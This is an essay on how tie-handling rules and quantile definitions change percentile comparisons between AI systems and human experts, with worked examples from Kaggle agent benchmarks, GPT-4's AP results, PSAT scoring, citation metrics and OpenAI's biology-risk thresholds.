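That competition took place on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. Researchers now often use its old leaderboards to compare AI agents with humans. *MLE-bench* (2024) awards an agent the medal it would have won in the original competition. Later work often reports the share of competitors an agent beat, under several names and with more than one formula.

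Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, introduced a measure called HumanRank. If a submission is at position p among N submissions on a leaderboard, its score is

s = 1 − p/N

Kaggle competitions may have a public leaderboard, which contestants see while they work, and a private one that decides the result. HumanRank is the average of s on the two leaderboards. The researchers describe it as the percentage of human competitors that the agent beats.

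The formula and the description agree only if p starts at zero. If positions start at one, as they normally do, the highest possible score is 1 − 1/N, which is below 1 even for an agent that beats everyone. Yet the paper reports an average score of 1.000000 for one competition across all eight models it tested. The best possible score would round to 1.000000 only if the leaderboard had more than two million entries. Another competition, on detecting insults in online comments, has an average of 0.995. *MLE-World* lists 50 teams for it, so first place would score only 0.98.

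The software most likely uses the number of entrants ahead of the agent as p. HumanRank is then the share of humans who did no better than the agent, which matches the description in words and equals B/n when there are no ties. Someone who puts an ordinary placing into the printed formula will count one person too few. This makes no practical difference on a leaderboard of thousands, but it lowers the result by two points on a leaderboard of 50. The invented model with a score of 36, which has two experts ahead of it, gets 83.3 if p is the number ahead and 75.0 if p is its placing.

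*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) repeats the printed formula and the averaging over two leaderboards. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) also uses the name HumanRank, but defines it in words as the mean percentage of human participants surpassed and does not mention averaging a public and a private leaderboard. *MLEvolve* (2026) defines its Beat Ratio in almost the same words.

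Two other papers give formulas that differ by one in the denominator. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) uses 100 × (1 − r/N), where r is the rank that Kaggle returned and N is the number of teams, so first place always scores below 100. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 × (N − R)/(N − 1), where R is the rank and N is the number of entries, so first place scores exactly 100.

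The choice of formula barely affects Tan and colleagues' results. Their sixteen competitions had between 1,174 and 4,978 teams, so one place changes a result by less than a tenth of a point. Their agent averaged 71.13 percent, 13.5 points more than an earlier system running on the same language model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported an average of 81.5 percent after 24 hours of work and 83.1 after 72. For a result of about 81.5 percent on a leaderboard of 50, switching from their formula to Tan and colleagues' would lower the result by 1.6 points, as much as the agent gained from the two extra days. Averaging over their thirty competitions reduces the effect of any one small leaderboard, and both of their figures use the same formula. Comparing them with results that use Tan and colleagues' formula would require multiplying each competition's figure by (N − 1)/N before averaging, which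 requires the size of every leaderboard.

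## Handling ties and coarse scores

Suppose the model scores 25 on the invented test instead of 36. Five of the twelve experts scored lower and two scored exactly 25. The below rule gives 5/12 (41.7 percent), the midpoint rule gives 6/12 (50.0 percent), and the at-or-below rule gives 7/12 (58.3 percent). One evaluator could report that the model is somewhat worse than the typical expert, and another could use the same scores to report that it is somewhat better.

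A model that scores 24 gets 41.7 percent under all three rules, and one that scores 26 gets 58.3 percent. The below rule therefore ranks a tied model as if it had scored slightly less than the two experts, and the at-or-below rule ranks it as if it had scored slightly more. The two rules differ by E/n, the share of the group with the same score as the model, which here is 2/12, or 16.7 percentage points.

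Some ties come only from rounding. If the model scored 25.4 percent and the two experts scored 24.8 and 25.1, an evaluator who checks the unrounded scores will find that the model beat both. Checking them doesn't help if the test itself has only a few possible scores.

### A test with four questions

In another invented example, twelve people take a four-question test. The table shows how many people got each score and the percentile rank of a model with that score.

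| Score | People | Below | Midpoint | At or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 58.3 | 70.8 | 83.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 |

A model that answers all four questions correctly is at the 83rd, 92nd or 100th percentile, depending on the rule. Each figure in the last column matches the "Below" figure one row down, so switching from the below rule to the at-or-below rule raises a model's percentile as much as one more correct answer would.

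Recruiting more people does not close this gap. If 1,200 people take the test and their scores fall in the same proportions, 1,000 score below perfect and 200 get a perfect score, so the three results are still 83.3, 91.7 and 100. However, adding the model to a group of that size has almost no effect.

A test with more possible scores narrows the average gap between the rules. At each score, the gap equals the share of people with that score. These shares add up to 100 percent, so with five possible scores the gap averages 20 points per score, however many people take part. A test with 100 questions has 101 possible scores, so the average gap is about one point, although it is wider where many people have the same score.

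Averaging a model's scores across runs can hide the problem of ties, because the average usually falls between the scores that people can get. Suppose one model takes the four-question test ten times and scores 2 nine times and 1 once. Its average of 1.9 beats three of the twelve people, or 25.0 percent. Another model scores 2 nine times and 3 once, and its average of 2.1 beats seven people, or 58.3 percent. The models differ by two correct answers out of forty, but by 33 percentile points. If the evaluator calculates the midpoint rank of each run and then averages the ranks, the models' percentiles are 39.2 and 44.6.

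### Ranges in the GPT-4 report

Many thousands of American high-school students take Advanced Placement (AP) exams to earn college credit, but the only possible marks are whole numbers from 1 to 5. Because the scores are coarse, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a range of percentiles for each of GPT-4's AP results. GPT-4 got a 5 in biology, and its range is 85th to 100th because 15 percent of students got a 5. The below rule gives the lower end of the range, and the at-or-below rule gives the upper end.

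GPT-3.5's score of 3 in AP Physics 2 has the widest range in the table, from the 30th to the 66th percentile. On a biology olympiad exam with a maximum of 150 points, the same model's range is only the 31st to the 33rd percentile.

In a bar chart of the same results, OpenAI plotted only the lower end of each range "to be conservative". According to the caption, this creates artifacts, such as the highest possible mark in AP Biology appearing as the 85th percentile. GPT-4 got the top mark on nine of the fifteen AP exams, and the lower ends of those nine ranges run from the 82nd percentile for microeconomics to the 91st for environmental science. GPT-4's 700 out of 800 on the SAT maths section, at about the 89th percentile, is plotted higher than seven of those nine top marks.

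The percentile ranges for neighbouring marks share an endpoint. In microeconomics, a version of GPT-4 that could not process images got a 4 (60th to 82nd), and the full version got a 5 (82nd to 100th). Someone who used the upper end of the range for the first version and the lower end for the full version would report the 82nd percentile for both.

Some ranges in the table don't come from ties. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, a score of 30 has a range of 6th to 12th percentile and a score of 36 has 10th to 19th. Ties can't explain this overlap, because everyone who scored 30 or less also scored less than 36. The organisers had not yet published percentiles for that year, so OpenAI extrapolated them and warned that they were very uncertain.

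The lower end of the range is conservative when a developer wants to show that a model is capable, but not when a developer wants to show that it is too weak to be dangerous. Martínez noted that the word "conservative" implies that GPT-4 may be even more capable than the figures suggest. However, the lower end accounts only for ties and does not correct for an unsuitable reference group.

### Why the midpoint rule averages 50

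If an evaluator ranks every member of a group within that group, the midpoint ranks always average exactly 50, however many ties there are. To see why, imagine a tournament in which each person plays everyone else once. The higher score wins one point, and a tie gives each player half a point. Everyone also gets half a point for a tie with themselves. Each pair of people shares one point, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total number of points is

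n(n − 1)/2 + n/2 = n²/2

A person's midpoint rank is their points divided by n, so the average rank across all n people is the total points divided by n², which is one half.

On the four-question test, the twelve people's ranks average 38.2 under the below rule and 61.8 under the at-or-below rule. *Percentile in Percentile* (2021), a paper on comparing scholars by their citations, includes a proof that the below rule always averages less than one half. If p is the share of the group with a given score, the average is

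(1 − sum of p² over all scores) / 2

For the four-question test, the sum of squares is 34/144, or 0.236, which gives 0.382.

This matters when an evaluator averages percentile ranks over many coarse tests. If all the tests resembled this one, an AI system that scored like a randomly chosen test-taker would average only 38 under the "below" rule, though readers will probably take 50 as the level of a typical person.

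### Win rates

A midpoint rank can also be read as a win rate in the tournament, with each tie counted as half a win. A model with a score of 25 beats 5 of the 12 experts and ties with 2, so its win rate is 5/12 + 1/12, or 50 percent. The experts' win rate against the model is also 50 percent, so the two add up to 100 percent. Under the below rule each side gets 41.7 percent, and under the at-or-below rule each gets 58.3 percent.

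Many evaluations compare single answers instead of whole test scores, and the win rates they report are not percentile ranks. In the GPT-4 report, for example, human raters compared answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent of them. Over a hundred such prompts, GPT-4 would almost certainly win more comparisons than it lost, so its chance of winning a contest of that length is much higher than 70 percent.

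The twelve-expert example shows how far apart the two kinds of win rate can be. Return to the model that scored 36 percent, and compare its answers with each expert's, question by question. The side that is right wins if the other is wrong, and otherwise they tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the model's win rate is 50 plus half the difference between its score and the experts' mean of 26.3:

50 + (36 − 26.3)/2 = 54.8 percent

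The same model has a percentile rank of 83.3. A small advantage on each question becomes a clear lead when the evaluator adds up the scores for the whole test.

### How the College Board changed its rule

The College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test in the United States and a preliminary version called the PSAT, used to apply the below rule. Its *SAT Percentile Ranks* (2013) defines the percentile rank as the percentage of college-bound seniors with a lower score, and its 2014 guide to the PSAT uses the same definition. In 2015 the College Board switched to the at-or-below rule for the PSAT. It still uses that rule in its current material, including *PSAT 10 Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* and *SAT School Day Understanding Scores for Students and Families* (2025).

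In *Problems with the New PSAT*, Sawyer, Reed and Ingersoll (2016), who founded a test-preparation company, calculated how much the change raised the percentiles. These are some of their figures for the maths section, with the same students in both columns.

| PSAT maths score | Old rule (below) | New rule (at or below) |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 59 | 61 |
| 510 | 55 | 59 |
| 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 490 | 45 | 50 |
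| 480 | 39 | 45 |

Percentiles rose by two to six points across the middle of the scale. As on the four-question test, each score's new percentile is the old percentile for the next score up.

The College Board also changed the reference group that year. The percentiles shown most prominently on score reports now compared students with all US students in their grade, including those who don't normally take the test. Together, the two changes moved a reading and writing score of 500 from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The tie rule accounts for four of those ten points and the reference group for six. (Sawyer and colleagues attribute the ten-point rise to maths in their text, but their tables put a maths score of 500 at the 58th percentile.)

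The critics called the at-or-below rule "just as valid" and perhaps easier to understand, but they complained that score reports did not mention the change, so students and school counsellors were comparing the new percentiles with the old ones. ACT, the College Board's main competitor, already used the at-or-below rule, and the critics suspected that the College Board also liked giving students higher numbers.

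A large group doesn't prevent ties, as the older PSAT figures show. The 2014 guide covers 1,579,720 high-school juniors, and each section is scored from 20 to 80. A writing score of 43 is at the 40th percentile and a score of 44 is at the 46th, so about 6 percent of the juniors, or roughly 95,000 people, scored exactly 43. Ties were smaller on the combined scale for the three sections, which ran from 60 to 240. No more than about 2 percent of the same juniors shared any one total near the middle. The SAT's combined scale had the same number of possible totals, and the College Board's *SAT Percentile Ranks for Males, Females and Total Group* (2011) lists 4,536 students with exactly 2080 points out of 2400, a share so small that 2070 and 2080 are both at the 96th percentile.

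### The dispute over citations

Researchers who study scientific publishing have argued at length about ties. They often rank a paper by its citation count among papers from the same field and year. Ties are common because many papers have no citations and many others have the same small number.

Ronald Rousseau proposed the at-or-below rule because the below rule penalises small groups. Under the below rule, the most cited of ten review articles can't get above the 90th percentile. Leydesdorff and Bornmann (2011), in *Percentile Ranks and the Integrated Impact Indicator (I3)*, describe how they adopted his proposal and then regretted it. If nine of ten papers have no citations, the at-or-below rule puts all nine at the 90th percentile. They also ranked 65 journals by an indicator that adds up the percentiles of each journal's papers. Under Rousseau's rule, the magazine *The Scientist* moved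 from 33rd place to above the previous leader, although 352 of its 392 items had never been cited.

The midpoint rule seemed a good compromise between the below and at-or-below rules. For the most cited of eight papers, the below rule gives 87.5 and the at-or-below rule gives 100. Leydesdorff (2012), in *Accounting for the Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Percentile Ranks*, treated the range between those figures as uncertainty, took the middle value of 93.75, and made this method the default in his software. Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Mutz (2012), in *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes*, pointed out that the midpoint rule also puts the middle paper of 41 at exactly 50, while the below rule gives 48.8 and the at-or-below rule gives 51.2.

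But the midpoint rule doesn't settle which papers belong to the top 10 percent, a common measure of excellence. *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators* (Waltman and Schreiber, 2012) gives the example of a field with 105 papers. Five have 20 citations, ten have 10, and the other ninety have none. The "top 10 percent" contains 14.3 percent of the field if the ten papers tied at 10 citations are included and 4.8 percent if they aren't. The midpoint rule puts all ten at 90.5, just above the cutoff of 90, so it also gives 14.3 percent.

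Waltman and Schreiber count each paper tied at the threshold as a fraction of a top paper. In a field of 105 papers, the top 10 percent is 10.5 papers. The five most cited papers fill five of those places, and the ten papers tied behind them share the remaining 5.5, so each counts as 0.55. The percentile ranks give the same fraction, because 55 percent of the range between a tied paper's below rank (85.7) and its at-or-below rank (95.2) lies above 90. Waltman and Schreiber proved that this method puts exactly 10 percent of a field in the top 10 percent for any pattern of ties, which makes comparisons between fields fairer. In real data on seven fields, they found that 3.6 percent of mathematics papers were exactly at the threshold of five citations, compared with 0.4 percent of biochemistry papers at the threshold of 39.

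Another reason for fractional counting was to stop one group's results from depending on citations to other people's work. Schreiber (2012), in *Inconsistencies of Recently Proposed Citation Impact Indicators and how to Avoid Them*, had found that new papers or citations for some scientists could change how others ranked against each other. Under one earlier correction for ties, a research group's share of top papers could rise from 7 to 15 percent because two papers by other people gained one citation each. With fractional counting, the share stays at 10 percent.

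GPT-4's AP results show what difference this would make for an AI system. Going by the lower ends of OpenAI's percentile ranges, GPT-4 was in the top 10 percent on one of the fifteen exams, environmental science. Going by the upper ends or the midpoints, it was in the top 10 percent on nine. Fractional counting gives a total of about 6.6. The 5 in biology, for example, counts as 10/15, or 0.67, because the 15 percent of students who got a 5 share the 10 percent of places at the top.

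Bornmann and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Percentile Measures of Citation Impact*, argued against the midpoint rule, which Bornmann had earlier supported. In their example of 21 papers, the four uncited papers have a midpoint rank of 9.5, so a reader might think about 10 percent of the papers are uncited when the true share is 19 percent. They recommend reporting either the share below or the share at or below, since both are actual percentages of papers. They also note that fractional counting rules out logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes. Zhou and Zhong (2012), in *The citation-based indicator and combined impact indicator*, preferred to use citation counts instead of percentile ranks.

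### Choosing a rule for ties

The below rule is the natural choice for a claim that a model *beat* some percentage of experts, but it can make a perfect score on an easy test look mediocre. If half the experts also got everything right, the model is at the 50th percentile even though it could not have done better. The rule can also leave an improved score at the same percentile while lowering another score's percentile. In an example from *Percentile in Percentile*, four papers have 0, 0, 1 and 2 citations, and the last two are at the 50th and 75th percentiles. When the third paper gains a citation and ties with the fourth, it stays at the 50th percentile and the fourth falls to the 50th. Under the midpoint rule, the third paper would rise from 62.5 to 75 and the fourth would fall from 87.5 to 75.

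The at-or-below rule gives 100 to anyone with the highest score, and 100 minus the result is the percentage of people who did better. The rule is misleading on very hard tests. Suppose nine of twelve experts score zero. A model that also scores zero is at the 75th percentile under this rule, at 37.5 under the midpoint rule, and at 0 under the below rule. Developers build tests that are too hard for most specialists, so this could happen in practice.

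For averages over many tests and for comparisons with win rates, the midpoint rule works best because it treats the model and the humans alike. It also gives a reasonable estimate of the model's rank on a finer test. If extra questions separated the model from the people it ties with, and it were equally likely to end up anywhere among them, it would beat half of them on average. That assumption is weakest for a perfect score, since a very strong model would probably beat most of the people who tied with it. Bornmann and Williams also objected that the midpoint rank need not correspond to an actual share of people. On the four-question test, a perfect score has a midpoint rank of 91.7, or eleven people out of twelve, but only ten scored lower.

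Fractional counting is useful for totals, such as the number of exams on which a model reached the top 10 percent. It can't settle whether a model reached the top 10 percent on a single test, because it can give a value such as 0.6 when the answer must be yes or no.

An evaluator can also break ties with a second measure. According to *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (2013), one research group ranks papers with equal citations by the standing of the journals they appeared in. This removes most ties, but the ranking then partly reflects journal standing. For a test, the obvious second measure is the time taken, and an AI system would win nearly every tie. On the four-question test, that would put its perfect score at the 100th percentile, as the at-or-below rule does.

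## Finding the score that marks a chosen percentile

To set an expert threshold, an evaluator starts with a percentage and looks for the score that goes with it. In the invented twelve-expert example, with scores of 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 25, 28, 30, 34, 41 and 46, 80 percent of the group is 9.6 people. Since there is no 9.6th expert, the evaluator needs a *quantile definition*, a formula that finds a score for a position between two people. (A quantile is a percentile score with the percentage written as a fraction, so the 80th percentile is the 0.8 quantile.)

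### Nine definitions

*Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages* (Hyndman and Fan, 1996) lists nine definitions that were common in software, now called types 1 to 9. Types 1 to 3 round to a whole position, so they return one person's score or, in one special case, the average of two. Types 4 to 9 interpolate, so they can return any value between two neighbouring scores.

SAS's *Sample quantiles*, an article on the software company's blog, gives a general recipe. Write p for the chosen fraction, here 0.8, and n for the size of the group. The interpolating types all calculate

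position = np + m

where m is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the type. A fractional position means going that fraction of the way to the next score, as in the opening section's textbook formula, which is type 6. The table writes each position in its usual form and applies it to the twelve experts.

| Type | Position | For 80% of 12 | Score | Default in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | np, rounded up | 10 | 34 | |
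| 2 | np, rounded up; if np is whole, the average of x(np) and x(np + 1) | 10 | 34 | SAS |
| 3 | np, rounded to the nearest whole number (halves go to the even one) | 10 | 34 | |
| 4 | np | 9.6 | 32.4 | |
| 5 | np + 1/2 | 10.1 | 34.7 | |
| 6 | (n + 1)p | 10.4 | 36.8 | Minitab, JMP |
| 7 | (n − 1)p + 1 | 9.8 | 33.2 | R, NumPy |
| 8 | (n + 1/3)p + 1/3 | 10.2 | 35.4 | |
| 9 | (n + 1/4)p + 3/8 | 10.175 | 35.2 | |

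Under type 7, for example, the position is 11 × 0.8 + 1 = 9.8, and the score is 30 + 0.8 × (34 − 30) = 33.2.

The invented model that scored 36 passes the 80th-percentile threshold under eight of the nine types and fails under type 6. By default, NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, puts the threshold at 33.2, while the quantiles function in Python's own statistics module puts it at 36.8. Excel's PERCENTILE.INC and PERCENTILE.EXC differ in the same way. An evaluator could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on which function they used, without deliberately choosing a quantile type.

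Some textbooks instead define the 80th percentile in words, as the lowest score that is greater than 80 percent of the scores. Lane gives this definition first, then a variant that replaces "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and warns that the two can give very different results when there is little data. For the twelve experts, the first definition gives 41 and the second gives 34. The expert who scored 34 beat nine of the twelve, or 75 percent, which isn't enough for the first definition, while the next expert, who scored 41, beat ten, or 83 percent.

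A threshold of 41 is odd for judging an AI system, because a model that scores 35 already outscores ten of the twelve experts but falls six points short. The threshold is the score of the expert who outscores ten others. That expert is one of the twelve and so ranks eleventh from the bottom, while a model from outside the group only has to score higher than the tenth expert to outscore ten people.

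### Matching the threshold to the counting rule

In the opening section, the model beat 83 percent of the experts but fell short of their 80th percentile because the rank came from one convention and the threshold from another. Most of the interpolating types are a counting rule run backwards. If k is an expert's position from the bottom and nobody ties, solving the position formula for p gives

- type 4: k / n, the at-or-below rule
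- type 5: (k − 1/2) / n, the midpoint rule
- type 6: k / (n + 1), Excel's PERCENTRANK.EXC
- type 7: (k − 1) / (n − 1), Excel's PERCENTRANK.INC

An evaluator who uses matching rank and percentile functions will not get a contradiction. PERCENTRANK.INC ranks the model's score of 36 at 84.4 percent, and PERCENTILE.INC puts the 80th percentile at 33.2, so both place the model above the 80th percentile. PERCENTRANK.EXC ranks the same score at 79.1 percent, and PERCENTILE.EXC puts the 80th percentile at 36.8, so both place the model below it.

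None of the nine methods reverses the below rule, which is the natural rule for a claim about beating people. A method that did would use position np + 1, which is 10.6 here and gives a score of 38.2. Lane's stricter wording is the same rule, but it rounds the position instead of interpolating, so it gives 41.

For a model outside the group, a simpler way to keep the two calculations consistent is to count how many experts it must beat. To beat at least 80 percent of these twelve experts, it must beat ten, which requires a score above 34. Types 1 to 3 give the same result, provided that the evaluator requires the model to *exceed* the threshold. If matching it is enough, a model that scores exactly 34 passes after beating only nine experts, or 75 percent. This matters more for types 1 to 3 than for the others because their thresholds are usually real people's scores, which a model can easily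 match on a short test.

### Langford's survey of quartiles

There are well over nine definitions. Langford (2006), in *Quartiles in Elementary Statistics*, looked at methods for calculating the quartiles, which are the 25th and 75th percentiles. He found seven in textbooks, five more in calculators and statistical packages, and at least another six in the literature. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the methods he describes give a lower quartile of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 or 2.

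Some of the disagreement comes from an easily overlooked choice about the middle score. Many textbooks tell students to find quartiles by splitting the data at the median and taking the median of each half. With an odd number of scores, the middle score can go in both halves or in neither. For the numbers 1 to 5, the lower quartile is 2 if the 3 goes in both halves and 1.5 if it goes in neither. The handbook for one popular calculator, the TI-83 Plus, seemed to Langford to describe including the middle score, but the calculator's results matched the method that leaves it out.

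That calculator, Minitab, SAS, Mathematica and Excel used five different definitions between them. One textbook reprinted output from three of these tools, whose methods differed. A student wrote to a mathematics help site because a calculator, two programs and pencil and paper had all given different quartiles.

Langford expected statisticians to reply that the differences are too small to matter. He answered by quoting John Freund and Benjamin Perles, who conceded that the numerical differences may be tiny but argued that when quartiles set the criteria for a decision, "the method of their calculation becomes of critical concern". Their example was a company that gives bonuses to the top quarter of its sales staff and fires the bottom quarter. An expert threshold for a dangerous capability is similar because a developer compares the model's score with a single number, and small differences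 in that number matter if the score is close to it.

Langford chose among the methods by checking them against a definition of a percentile. For example, at least 80 percent of the scores must be at or below the 80th percentile, and at least 20 percent must be at or above it. If a range of numbers qualifies, the percentile is the middle of that range. He found that only type 2 always satisfies this definition.

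Of the twelve experts, at least ten must be at or below the threshold, because nine are only 75 percent, and at least three must be at or above it, because two are only 16.7 percent. Only 34 meets both conditions, with ten experts at or below it and three at or above it. NumPy's 33.2 has only nine at or below it, and type 6's 36.8 has only two at or above it.

### Why Hyndman and Fan preferred type 8

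Langford's test concerns the twelve people in the group. Hyndman and Fan were more interested in the population the sample came from, and they recommended type 8 as a standard for all software. They chose it because it is approximately *median-unbiased*, meaning that over many samples its estimate is too high about as often as it is too low, whatever the distribution of scores in the population.

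The twelve-expert example shows where the odd-looking thirds come from. Suppose an evaluator could draw many groups of twelve from a large profession, and let Q be the score that 80 percent of the profession falls below. The tenth-lowest score in a group is below Q if at least ten of the twelve people are. The probability of that is

0.283 + 0.206 + 0.069 = 0.558

where the three terms are the chances that exactly ten, eleven and twelve people fall below Q. A threshold at the tenth expert's score is therefore too low 56 percent of the time. A threshold at the eleventh expert's score is too low only 27 percent of the time, and otherwise too high. To balance the errors, the threshold should be a little above the tenth score, roughly (0.558 − 0.5) / 0.283 = 0.21 of the way to the eleventh. Type 8 puts it at position 10.2.

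Type 6 instead uses the average share of the profession below a given expert, which is k/(n + 1). For the tenth of twelve experts, that average is 76.9 percent, while the median share is about 78.4. The average is lower because the share can fall far below 80 percent in an unlucky group but can't exceed it by more than 20 points. An evaluator who wants the average to reach 80 percent therefore has to go further up the list, to position 10.4. Type 9 is designed for populations with a bell-shaped distribution. Type 5 is much older than the others and, according to Hyndman and Fan, popular among hydrologists.

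The recommendation has had little effect on defaults. In *Sample quantiles 20 years later*, Hyndman counts 43 citations of the original paper in its first ten years and 457 in the next ten. He attributes part of the increase to a new quantile function that he and Ivan Frohne wrote for R, a programming language for statistics. The function offers all nine types, but R kept type 7 as its default. SAS still defaults to type 2. The original paper made these differences easy to look up, but analysts who want type 8 still have to select it.

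It is the best-supported choice for an expert threshold meant to represent a profession. For a statement about the twelve people who took the test, Langford's argument for type 2 is stronger, and type 2 has the practical advantage that a reader can identify the person who got the resulting score. The choice between them moves the threshold by 1.4 points in this example, much less than recruiting another twelve experts would.

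### Where the definitions disagree most

At any percentile, the interpolating types place the threshold within one position of each other, however large the group. For the 80th percentile, their positions run from np to np + 0.8, where n is the group size and p is 0.8. The resulting difference in score is the difference in position multiplied by the gap between neighbouring scores. In a large group these gaps are usually tiny, so the choice of type makes little difference. When SAS compared its default with R's on 100 random numbers drawn uniformly from a range, the two sets of percentiles were nearly indistinguishable on a graph.

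In a small group, the gaps are usually widest near the top, where thresholds for experts tend to be. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the nine types for the twelve experts, and the result of Lane's stricter wording.

| Percentile | Lowest of nine | Highest of nine | "Greater than" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| 75th | 30 | 33 | 34 |
| 80th | 32.4 | 36.8 | 41 |
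| 90th | 39.6 | 44.5 | 46 |
| 95th | 41 | 46 | none |

The median is the safest percentile to choose. Types 2 and 5 to 9 always put it at the middle score, or halfway between the two middle scores if the number of scores is even. Types 1, 3 and 4 can give a different value, and Langford dismisses them partly for that reason. For example, type 4 puts the median of 1, 2 and 3 at 1.5. The difference doesn't show up with the twelve experts because both middle scores are 25, so every type gives a median of 25.

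A 95th percentile of twelve people means very little. Types 1, 2, 6, 8 and 9 return the top expert's 46, so the "95th-percentile expert" is just the best one. Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC returns an error because position 13 × 0.95 = 12.35 is past the twelfth and last score. Lane's stricter wording gives no result either, since even the top expert beat only 91.7 percent of the group.

Regulators sometimes specify the method. In a comment under the SAS article, the researcher Richard DiSalvo describes American drinking-water rules that use the 90th percentile of a set of water samples. States may choose between rounding to the nearest sample (type 3) and interpolating (type 4), but unlike most evaluators, each state has a written rule that others can check. With five samples, the rules require the average of the two highest, and with fewer than five, the highest. On numbers like those in the twelve-expert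 example, a state that rounds would get 41 and a state that interpolates would get 39.6.

### OpenAI's expert thresholds

For example, three of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, have 80th-percentile thresholds. A fourth uses a *consensus* score, which OpenAI calculates by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. All four ask about fixing or carrying out laboratory procedures.

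OpenAI reports a raw score and a refusal-adjusted score for Astra on each test. The raw score can understate Astra's capability because safety training makes the model refuse some questions. The refusal-adjusted score counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Experts | Threshold | Astra, raw | Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
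| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |
| Tacit knowledge | not stated | 80 (consensus) | 63.33 | 90.00 |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold. On raw scores only two would be, because Astra exceeds the threshold on the tacit knowledge test only when refusals count as successes. Counting refusals this way also adds 15 points on TroubleshootingBench, more than three times the 4.4-point spread among the nine definitions in the twelve-expert example.

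The Astra card does not state a quantile definition or list the individual experts' scores, so outside readers cannot recalculate the thresholds. But they can work out from each group's size which positions in the ranked scores each definition would use, and the published results limit what a different definition could change.

#### Thirty-six virologists and the 78th percentile

OpenAI estimates the 80th-percentile score on the virology test as 31 percent, rounding up the 30.8 percent that SecureBio gives for the 78th percentile of the 36 experts. The 30.8 percent score may also be the actual 80th-percentile score, even though SecureBio labels it with a slightly lower percentile.

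With 36 people, the 29th-lowest expert beats 28 of them if there are no ties, and 28/36 is 77.8 percent. The below rule therefore puts this expert at the 78th percentile. To find the *score* at the 80th percentile, NumPy's default uses position

35 × 0.8 + 1 = 29

which is the same expert. Types 1, 2 and 3 also lead there, because 36 × 0.8 = 28.8 rounds to 29. If the 30.8 percent belongs to the 29th expert, it is both the 78th percentile under a common counting rule and the 80th under four of the nine quantile definitions.

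The 77.8 percent figure could also come from the at-or-below rule, which would make that expert the 28th, because 28 people scored the same or lower. In that case 30.8 slightly underestimates the 80th percentile, by an amount that depends on the 29th expert's unpublished score. The Astra card doesn't state which rule produced the "78th percentile", so the reader can't tell whether OpenAI moved from one expert's score towards another's or only changed the label.

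Astra's result doesn't depend on which quantile definition is used. Its raw score is almost 25 points above the threshold, and no definition can put a percentile above the highest human score. SecureBio had already found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on its virology test, and Astra later scored 57.8 percent, the highest SecureBio had seen on that test, so even a threshold at the top of the human group would probably not have changed the verdict.

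#### What the 54 percent measures

Astra fell short of the threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Eighty percent of the 19 experts is 15.2 people, so the score that marks the threshold depends on the convention. Types 1, 2 and 6 all use the sixteenth-lowest score, type 3 uses the fifteenth-lowest, and the other types give values between those two scores. The stricter textbook wording uses the seventeenth-lowest.

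Astra's raw score of 41.36 fails under all of them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives the median expert's score on this test as 42 percent, and no sensible definition puts the 80th percentile below the median. The refusal-adjusted score of 45.37 is above the median, so it could pass in principle. If 54 percent is the sixteenth expert's score and the fifteenth expert scored 45 or less, type 3 would put the threshold below Astra's adjusted score. But then five experts would have scored within three points above the median, with a gap of nine points before the next expert, which seems unlikely.

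It is less clear what the 54 percent represents. OpenAI called it the "consensus expert baseline" in the GPT-5.2 card (December 2025) and again in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). By September, the same number, from the same 19 scientists, was described as the 80th-percentile expert's performance.

A consensus score measures how well a group does when it votes, which is different from a percentile score. A group can do much better than most of its members because members often make different mistakes, while their correct answers match. Suppose three experts answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong. Each expert scores 67 percent, but the majority answer is right every time, so the consensus score is 100 percent whichever quantile definition is used.

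A consensus baseline can be much higher than the 80th-percentile expert's score. On the tacit knowledge test in the GPT-5.2 card, the consensus baseline is a score of 80 percent, while the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 percent. If the older label for ProtocolQA is right and 54 percent is a consensus baseline, the true 80th percentile could be well below 54, perhaps low enough for Astra's adjusted score to pass. But the newer label may be a correction, since it isn't obvious how to find the most common answer when experts write their own instead of picking from a list. In that case, the 80th percentile is 54 percent, as labeled.

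OpenAI already treats Astra as High, so a higher count of passed tests would not have changed its decision. The label matters more for a future model that scores around 50 percent.

The virology test has a similar discrepancy. The experts' score of 22.1 percent appears as a median in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards and as a mean in the Astra card. OpenAI now uses 31 percent as the threshold for this test, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the threshold, but a reader who wants to know how the typical virologist did can't tell which description is correct.

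#### Twelve scientists and GPT-6 Luna

TroubleshootingBench has twelve experts, so the positions range from 9.6 under type 4 to 10.4 under type 6, as in the first table. If the tenth expert scored 36.4, switching to type 6 would reverse Astra's result only if the eleventh scored more than 30 points higher than the tenth.

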